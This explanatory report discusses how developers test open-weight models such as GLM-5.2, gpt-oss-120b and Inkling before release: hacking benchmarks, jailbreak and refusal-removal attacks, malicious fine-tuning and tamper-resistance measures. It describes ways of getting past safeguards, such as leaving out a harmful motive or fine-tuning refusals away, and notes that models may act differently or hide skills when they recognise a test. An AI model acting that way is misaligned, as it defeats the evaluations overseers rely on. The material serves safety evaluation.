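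CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used two main hacking benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI turned off the closed models' external safeguards for these capability tests to reduce refusals. The table gives percentage scores with standard errors for these two benchmarks and two software engineering benchmarks.

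| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | not tested | 32 (estimated) | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
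| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |

GLM-5.2 was clearly behind the best closed models at hacking. To measure how far behind, CAISI combined its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

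The method reduces each model's hacking ability to a single score, which loses information. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but was far behind it on ExploitBench, and one score per model can't reproduce both results. Model M's developer is concerned about intrusions into small organisations, so it should look at the benchmark closest to that harm as well as the combined score.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate with different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty. The hardest level has only eight tasks, so the match there is weak evidence. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

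AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it involves 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and they have no active defenders.

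The resulting lag of four to seven months indicates how long defenders have to prepare. It is shorter than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 also did better on short, bounded tasks than on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research on real targets. For general ability, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These estimates vary with the benchmark and the open model chosen, so a developer should not treat any one of them as its own model's lag.

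GLM-5.2 refused far more requests in one CAISI test than in SaferAI's evaluation, and the framing of the requests probably explains much of the difference. CAISI gave the model 30 hacking requests that stated a harmful purpose, and it refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In SaferAI's evaluation, it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks (dual-use tasks have both legitimate and harmful uses), according to The Next Web, which relayed a TechCrunch report. When CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, which simply asked it to build working attacks, it refused none of those either.

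A developer that tested only openly malicious requests would therefore conclude that the safeguards worked, although a user could avoid most refusals by leaving out the motive. Anthropic's researchers found similar weaknesses in the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but CAISI's earlier results are consistent with this finding.

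If Z.AI had seen CAISI's results before June 16, it would have known that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking, that it would build attacks without objecting, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI notes that Z.AI published no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards. GLM-5.2 scored about 23% above the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive. A rule like Model M's would therefore have ruled out immediate publication, although the comparison with an estimated score is rough. Testing first would have delayed publication by perhaps three weeks. Later in July, the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

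### Four reasons to distrust a result

Test questions can leak into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce answers it has seen, so a lower score on new or private tests is a common sign of leakage. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private benchmark. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on the private PortBench. Leakage could cause this pattern, but so could a real difference in the skills the two benchmarks require. Opus 4.8 also did worse relative to GPT-5.5 on the private benchmark, where it lost after beating GPT-5.5 on the public one.

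A leak on a hacking test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If Model B, the baseline, had seen some of the exercises and Model M had not, the comparison would therefore understate the risk that Model M adds. If refusal prompts leaked, training on those exact prompts would make Model M look safer than it is with other requests.

One defence is to test on vulnerabilities that became public only after the models finished training. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, did this with 15 bugs that the maintainers of Fider, an open-source web application, had recently fixed. They cut off internet access so that the models couldn't look up the fixes. Fifteen bugs are too few to distinguish models of similar ability, and the method depends on developers accurately reporting their models' training cutoff dates.

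Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. They might refuse more reliably than in ordinary use, or hide a dangerous skill. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the ability to recognise tests, which such behaviour requires, in 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. For each layer of each model, the researchers used 203 example prompts to build a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They measured how well the probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in a second set of 400. The best probes worked better in larger models, and the paper describes the relationship as a power law that could help forecast the behaviour of future models.

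That forecast goes beyond the evidence. The measure of a probe's success has a maximum, so it cannot keep rising with model size as a power law does. The researchers also picked the best probe from each model's layers, and larger models generally have more layers, which gives them more chances to produce a good probe by luck. The researchers left the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, out of the main analysis because of signs of test-data contamination. Most importantly, a probe can show that a model's internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that the model changes its answers because of that difference.

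Testers can check for that more directly by rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary use. Suppose Model M gives no harmful answers to the 300 original requests but six to the rewritten versions. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. The developer should then use the higher rate and look for what in the original wording made the model more cautious.

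The same weights can behave differently on different hosting set-ups, which is another source of error. Hosts often compress weights by storing each number in fewer bits. They also wrap each message in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. In the evaluation-awareness study, the probes worked much better on gpt-oss-20b with Hugging Face's default template than with two alternatives. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.AI appeared to serve that version to users. It then reproduced two of Z.AI's published scores to check that the set-up was sound. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommended for the subject.

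If testers cannot reproduce the developer's scores, they should check the set-up before drawing conclusions about the model. They should also change one thing at a time. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and a filter, to a version hosted by another company, with neither. Both set-ups are realistic for users, but any difference in results could come from the host, the reasoning or the filter.

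Finally, testers may not try hard enough to get the model's best performance. Tencent's security researchers put GLM-5.2 inside Atuin, a system whose specialised agents divide up the work of finding and reproducing software flaws. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that the system solved 1,278 of 1,507 tasks, or 84.8%, with one attempt at each. Atuin had solved 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1, a difference that could be luck. Z.AI's later and more capable GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the same benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The test conditions may have differed, but the figures suggest that good tools can make up for a weaker model on this kind of task.

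A score that is still rising when the budget runs out suggests that testers put in too little effort. AISI checked for this by repeating its short tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the original limit, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. But AISI did not tune its methods to the open models, and acknowledges that it probably underestimated them slightly. Testers can also read the transcripts of failed attempts. If Model M found the right vulnerability but misused a tool, the developer should fix the tool and run the exercise again before recording a failure.

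### What users can change after release

Tests of the published version measure the least that a determined user can get from it. CAISI calls its refusal results a lower bound because it tested only prompts and did not try any version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. Capability scores are also lower bounds, because after release users can fine-tune the model for hacking and build better tools around it for years. The developer's test covers only the tools that existed at the time.

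Attackers can also afford more attempts than most testers make. AISI's results come from ten runs per model through its simulated network. It estimated that one 100-million-token run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. The novice in Model M's plan has $1,000, enough for 21 runs with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and would need only one to succeed.

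If the unmodified Model M had solved 50 exercises, the developer could have stopped testing and withheld the weights, because attackers could always use the model as it was. Its score of 36 and its 300 refusals do not justify publishing it.

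## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

To find out what a hostile user could do with a model, the developer has to modify a private copy as that user might. It trains the copy to stop refusing requests, trains it further in the field of concern, and measures the result. OpenAI did all of this with gpt-oss-120b in the summer of 2025. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab did at least part of it with two open-weight models in July 2026.

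### Assuming that every safeguard fails

Testing a model with its safeguards removed is a deterministic analysis with a conservative assumption. Reactor engineers assume that a pipe has broken, and testers similarly assume that refusal training and filters provide no protection. The testers then look for the highest score the model can reach in a dangerous field and compare it with the limit. The assumption is fairly mild for open-weight models, because versions without refusals already exist for many published models.

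The simplest version of the test uses a helpful-only variant, a copy that testers have trained to comply with requests instead of refusing them. This reveals abilities that the original model has but that its refusals hide. Testers can then train the copy to be better at hacking or biology, which may add abilities the original lacked. Capability elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full abilities.

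Testing a model with its safeguards removed tends to underestimate the worst case. The true worst case is the highest score over every method an attacker might use, while testers find only the highest score over the methods they try, which cannot be higher except by luck. A score above the limit is therefore enough to show that the model's worst case exceeds it, but a score below the limit may only mean that the testers missed something. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving a tighter upper bound on worst-case behaviour than ordinary testing does. This is true only for attackers whose methods, data and money are no better than the testers' own, so most arguments about these tests are about how hard the testers tried.

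Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards grows as models get larger. A developer that relied on ordinary tests would therefore misjudge larger models more. They want developers to estimate the gap before training, while it is still possible to change the model's size or training data.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Earlier open-weight releases mostly came with refusal rates for unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these rates describe only the released version. They tried to train gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning.

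The limit was the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. The framework also tracks hacking and AI self-improvement. The researchers did no malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement because they thought gpt-oss was far from the limit there and extra training was unlikely to change that.

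Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from nothing but could train an existing one a good deal further. To play the part, the researchers used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the software rewards the attempts that succeed.)

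They first produced a helpful-only variant, which refused almost no unsafe requests. It kept its scores on general benchmarks, so removing the refusals had not damaged the model. All the later experiments included this variant.

For biology, the researchers trained a copy of the model to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest from human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they gave the copy extra training on that task. They then ran four tests on it, most of them harmless stand-ins for steps that a weapon maker would find difficult.

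| Test | Human comparison | The maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts; level with the other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on, little-known knowledge | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | One point above o3; similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: find the error in a published protocol | 54% (experts) | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
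| TroubleshootingBench: the same task with unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile of experts) | Below the experts and o3; clearly above the other open models |

The first row of the table is the best argument for testing without refusals. The published gpt-oss-120b scored zero on those questions because it declined to answer them, but after fine-tuning it beat the human experts. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish would have recorded no ability.

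The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test and lower on the other three. o3 also leads on that one test in the model card, where OpenAI tested the final version instead of the near-final one that Wallace and colleagues used. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss without a browser. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four tests of its own and found the altered model 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing, and about level with o3.

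In a side experiment, Wallace and colleagues examined the effect of filtering training data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biological datasets in gpt-oss's training text, but not in that of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had not noticeably weakened it. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore gain little by putting the data back, although they also list further training on the filtered documents among the things that might have raised their scores. The experiment provides little evidence about more thorough filtering.

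The researchers trained a copy of the model on 264 capture-the-flag hacking challenges, giving it a command line and a browser that could not open pages containing solutions. Its improvement on professional-level challenges, which they had kept out of the training, was within the margin of error. It scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's model card. The researchers also tested it on five simulated networks that required several steps in sequence. Neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of them unaided.

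Several things may explain the small gain. The original model never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered model didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts and got useful information from it in only 4%. Most failures came from weaknesses that have little to do with hacking, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. The model had already had a great deal of general training in these areas, and a modest amount of hacking practice did not fix the weaknesses.

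Wallace and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could make up for lack of skill with more attempts. They modelled the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent, while a smaller α means that the model tends to fail repeatedly in the same way. With p at 5%, reaching 75% takes about 27 attempts when α is 1 and about 730 when α is 0.5. From their data, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since the model card describes only 16 attempts per challenge.

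OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded from the results that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues write that the findings contributed to the decision to release the model, which OpenAI did on August 5, 2025, but they do not claim that the findings alone settle the level of risk.

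The safety argument is that the altered gpt-oss did no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, so gpt-oss was also below High. This depends mostly on the judgement about o3. If that judgement was wrong, the conclusion about gpt-oss contains the same error. OpenAI can still restrict o3, but the gpt-oss weights are already public.

### The outside review

Before it published the weights, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise the method: METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent.

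METR (2025) published its own account that October. It had submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth. METR counted eight of the 17 as implemented, while OpenAI counted nine. OpenAI added training on faulty protocols, separated failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability, and plotted how scores changed with more attempts. It also replaced an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated models' performance, and reran every model.

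ProtocolQA mattered because, by METR's account, it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. With 108 questions, a score near 54% has a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points, so a classification that depended largely on this test would have been fragile. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench in response to the reviewers, and o3 fell short of the experts there as well. That result helps, but the models and the experts answered only 52 questions on it, so its standard error is larger still.

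OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It replied that it reaches the decision through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, its reasons for them or how it had recorded them. An outsider can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the limit. METR suggested that a developer could show its thresholds to the public or to reviewers before each round of testing.

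One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI declined concerned attackers who use several models together. An attacker could send the harmless parts of a project to a strong closed model and use an open model only where the closed one refuses. A reviewer asked for a comparison to show how much an open model could fill those gaps. OpenAI answered that closed models seldom refused its stand-in tests, so the comparison would reveal little about truly malicious work. OpenAI's description of its tests is fair, but the question remains open, and testing a single model cannot answer it.

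The review was also narrow. OpenAI showed METR a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from an altered version of o4-mini, but asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its post. At the company's request, METR made one material edit, removing a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, and it states that its conclusions did not change. The post is good evidence that the method improved, but METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

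### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines published Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on July 15, 2026. It held back Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion, for another two weeks while it finished testing. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how it assessed both models. Because neither was at the frontier, the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising them, might make harmful abilities easier to use.

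In internal tests, the company checked its models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry, biology, nuclear and radiological matters and hacking, and for the ability to use it in realistic settings. The tests also covered ordinary misuse, including misuse involving models acting as agents, and harmful requests in 17 languages and in text, image and audio form, each paired with a harmless lookalike. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable people, FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons-related and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for loss-of-control behaviour such as scheming and sabotage.

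Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned helpful-only variants of both models and ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. It reports that the variants gave no new help with such tasks and were comparable to existing open models. It concluded from all three kinds of testing that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

Its account of the variants describes training them to comply, but not the extra training in hacking and biology that OpenAI had also tried. Going by that description, the test covered only part of what OpenAI had done. Leaving out the extra training would have mattered little for gpt-oss in hacking, where it achieved almost nothing. In biology, OpenAI attributed most of the gain to removing refusals and to browsing. The effect of further training on Inkling, a much stronger model, is harder to know.

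Readers cannot check the conclusion from the published numbers. Three of the 24 rows of benchmark results in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concern safety, and all three describe the published model with its refusals in place. The table combines them with the corresponding rows from the company's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). A high score means the model resisted harmful requests or, in the middle column, answered legitimate ones.

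| Model | FORTRESS, harmful requests | FORTRESS, legitimate requests | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

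All of these models score above 98% on StrongREJECT, so it no longer distinguishes them. FORTRESS does, and Inkling scores better on it than the other open models in the table. But the figures in the first and last columns are irrelevant once someone removes the refusals. To support its conclusion, the company would need to compare the helpful-only variants' scores on weapons and hacking with those of rival models, and neither card includes that comparison. OpenAI published comparisons of this kind for gpt-oss, so a developer can do it without giving attackers much help.

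There is also little outside evidence. Thinking Machines made Apollo Research's result public. Apollo Research's own list of pre-release assessments, in *Scheming research*, gives a short finding for each model and includes GPT-5.6 Sol from the same month, but not Inkling. Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the card was much shorter than the ones he had come to expect from American laboratories.

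The conclusion is still plausible for hacking. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. GLM-5.2 had been free to download for a month by then, so an attacker who wanted an open model for hacking had little reason to prefer Inkling. But this is an inference from general ability, and it is weaker for biology, where specialised knowledge matters more.

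### Whose budget, how much training, which tools

Researchers running a worst-case test choose how severe an attack to simulate, starting with whose resources to imitate. The relevant budget is that of the best-funded person likely to publish an altered version of the model, because attackers with little money can download it.

OpenAI's imagined attacker could spend millions. The computing used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, so the attacker's budget would be a large fraction of that or even match it. The attacker mainly lacks the expertise to build such a model. METR pointed out that this description leaves out a biology start-up that might retrain the model heavily for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then build on. OpenAI had not asked its reviewers to consider this case. Because the start-up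 would have no wish to hide its work, it is a more likely source of a strong biological model than a well-funded terrorist.

A large budget also achieves less than it appears to if the training data are poor. Wallace and colleagues list the small size and narrow range of their data among the study's main limitations. They had plenty of cryptography puzzles for the hacking model but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. However, they note that some of their biological datasets took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.

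Testers can judge whether they have trained a model enough by tracking its score on tasks held out of training. Once the score stops rising, more of the same training is unlikely to help, though different training might. OpenAI used a separate set of hacking challenges to decide when to stop. It also tried other techniques, such as training on another model's successful examples and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points.

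Tools can matter more than training. Browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology results, so a test without it would have understated the danger. The company's hacking tests used a simpler set-up, in which the model worked alone with a terminal and a browser, although published research had already shown that systems that divide work among several agents do better. Tencent's later results with Atuin, its multi-agent system, suggest that this omission mattered.

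The last choice is which baseline to compare against. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model. They tested the rival open models without fine-tuning, and mostly without browsing, because they lacked the resources to do the same for all of them. The comparison therefore overstates the added risk from gpt-oss, which errs on the side of caution for a developer deciding whether to publish.

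The baseline also changed while OpenAI was testing. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Then Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared, and OpenAI concluded from comparisons with them that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. SecureBio had finished its analysis before they came out, which is why its comparison shows a lead for gpt-oss. Because shifts in the baseline can add up over successive releases, Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

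Model M's testers imitate the criminal group in their plan, working with $100,000 and one month. (All of these figures are illustrative.) Without its refusals, Model M solves 38 of the 100 exercises, against 36 for the version meant for publication. After training for hacking, it solves 44. The testers read the failures and find several in which the model had identified the flaw but lost its connection while waiting for a slow command. They repair the tool, and the score rises to 47. They then give the same repaired tool to Model B, the rival, and its score rises from 40 to 42.

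Comparing Model M's highest score of 47 with Model B's old score of 40 would have exaggerated the difference between the models, because part of the gain came from the tool. But 47 would still exceed a limit of 44, which is 5% above Model B's new score. Under the plan's written limits, Model M's score puts it in the yellow zone, so the developer has to restrict access and review the release.

With 100 exercises, the 95% confidence interval for the score of 47 runs from about 37% to 57%, which includes the red limit of 50. The score may also slightly overestimate what this training achieved, because the highest of several scores tends to benefit from luck. A larger worry is that the developer never tried a budget of $1 million. Someone with that much might publish a stronger version, and three more solved exercises would have stopped the release.

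### Signs of a weak attempt

When a model with its safeguards removed scores low, either it lacks the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. They can look for several kinds of evidence to tell which.

The easiest problem to spot is a model that still refuses, which is why METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning. Clumsy training can also remove the refusals but damage the model. Testers can catch this by checking that its scores in unrelated subjects have not dropped, as OpenAI did with a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

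OpenAI's testing looks more complete in biology than in hacking, judging by whether scores were still rising when it ended. In biology, having the model answer a question repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help. In hacking, scores were still rising with the number of attempts, so the researchers could extrapolate to 367 attempts.

Transcripts of failed attempts show that OpenAI's hacking model often failed because it managed its time poorly and had trouble with its tools. Outsiders can sometimes fix such faults with better software, without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues read these failures as a sign that hacking practice could not help much, but they are equally a sign that someone with a better set-up could get further. The hacking result therefore deserves less confidence than the biology result.

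There was also no example of the method working in hacking. In biology, scores rose from zero to above the expert level, which showed that the method could bring out a hidden ability. The hacking training barely changed any score, which could equally mean that the model had no hidden ability or that the training was weak. A developer could tell which by first applying its method to a model whose hacking ability others have already raised, and checking that it gets a similar gain. If it can't reproduce a known gain, its failure to find a new one is weak evidence that the model has no hidden ability.

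Changes made after the test can also make its results inaccurate. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the model's training data, later stages of training, architecture, tools or planned release method. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and expected the final version to be similar. That is reasonable if the changes were small, and OpenAI reported figures for the final version in the model card.

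### Methods that nobody has invented yet

Even a thorough test can use only the methods available at the time. Later users may train the model in ways nobody has thought of or combine it with models that don't exist yet, and more testing before release doesn't solve this problem.

A developer can allow for gains from later methods by setting the limit below the level it considers dangerous, as Model M's developer did. But that developer chose the size of the gap by judgement, without data on how large those gains usually are. Tse and colleagues ask developers to report the remaining risk of open-weight models with wider uncertainty than for models behind an API. This is sensible, but they don't specify how much wider.

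One reply to the objection is that progress produces new models as well as new methods, so an attacker who has a better technique in 2027 will probably apply it to a 2027 model. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b 24 points on its index of general ability and gave Inkling 41, less than a year after gpt-oss came out. Few attackers would now spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss. The reply works for marginal risk as long as other developers keep publishing stronger models. It does not help if those stronger models are the danger, and it fails for a developer whose model stays the best open one for a long time.

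Capability tests, such as hacking and biology benchmarks, also miss a kind of harm that doesn't depend on the open model's own abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that malicious actors may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where they are harder to find because a company controls and monitors access. This risk is particularly relevant to a developer that trains its open and closed models with similar safety methods, as OpenAI did.

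### What happened after gpt-oss came out

OpenAI expected people to remove gpt-oss's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions without its safeguards have appeared since the release. This supports OpenAI's decision to test the model as though it had no refusals, because refusals would not have kept it within its limits for long.

The forecast that gpt-oss would not advance the frontier of open models for long was also correct, since DeepSeek and Alibaba matched it within weeks. OpenAI's study gave the industry a method for worst-case testing, but its closest rivals were not required to use it.

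Wallace and colleagues thought in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. Open models have since become much better at hacking. None of the models in the 2025 study could complete a simulated network unaided. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 could get about a third of the way through the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network. The two networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a developer that reused OpenAI's tests today with the 2025 models as its baseline would learn very little.

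Nobody has tested the central prediction, that even a skilled and well-funded attacker could not train gpt-oss-120b to the High level. The hundreds of altered versions don't test it, because removing refusals only exposes what the model could already do. An outsider's version that clearly beat o3 on the same biology tests would be evidence against the prediction. But anyone making one for harmful purposes would have no reason to publish its scores, and OpenAI can't see what people do with the weights.

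*Beyond the Binary* reports that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as of February 2026, but warns against taking that as evidence of safety. One would expect no known disaster involving gpt-oss so far if OpenAI was right, but also if it was somewhat wrong and few people had both the skill and the desire to cause one.

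## Measuring how hard the safeguards are to remove

A worst-case test assumes that attackers can remove a model's safeguards without spending any time or money. Tests of tamper resistance measure how much of each they would need. A developer deciding whether to publish a model could count refusals or missing knowledge as protection if removing them took a year and several million dollars, but should rely on the worst-case score alone if it takes an afternoon.

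### What the tests measure

Testers fine-tune a copy of the model as an attacker might. At intervals, they measure how much harmful help it gives and how well it still performs ordinary tasks, since the training may have damaged it. Researchers usually reduce the resulting curve to one number, the amount of training at which the safeguard fails.

Most papers give the amount of training in steps. In one step, the software shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Other papers count examples, tokens or computing time. Steps are easy to report, but the number of examples per step varies between papers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 16 passages of text per step, while *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 64 in most of its tests of a defence called TAR. So 10,000 steps in the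 first study covered 160,000 passages, only two and a half times the 64,000 covered by 1,000 steps in the second.

Any figure for how hard the safeguards are to remove also depends on the method of attack, and the figure for the quickest method is the one that matters. As with worst-case scores, testers cannot try every method, so a figure from a single method tends to exaggerate how safe the model is.

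Some ways of getting around or weakening safeguards don't involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources. Casper and colleagues add that pruning a model, compressing it or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards, and that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant models against deliberate attacks of these kinds.

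*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) tests a model every 100 steps during 500 steps of hostile training and scores the whole run instead of only the end. Each test multiplies S, the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, by C, its average score on general tests. The final score is in effect the average of S × C over the run. A model whose safeguards last 400 steps therefore scores higher than one whose safeguards fail after 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

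By this measure, a model defended with TAR came last of eleven, with 0.145. It averaged 0.917 on S but only 0.144 on C, so the defence had badly damaged the model. The S score also looks suspicious, because random guessing on four-option questions gives an error rate of about 75%. A rate of 92% suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. Small differences in the ranking, such as 0.321 for a model with another defence and 0.316 for an undefended relative, mean little because each test had only 100 questions.

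### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It tested 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Two are ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six train the model on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

TamperBench measures harm with StrongREJECT, the benchmark on which Inkling and its rivals all scored above 98% for resisting harmful requests. TamperBench instead scores each answer from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more compliant, specific and convincing answers, so a higher score means more harm. It measures usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

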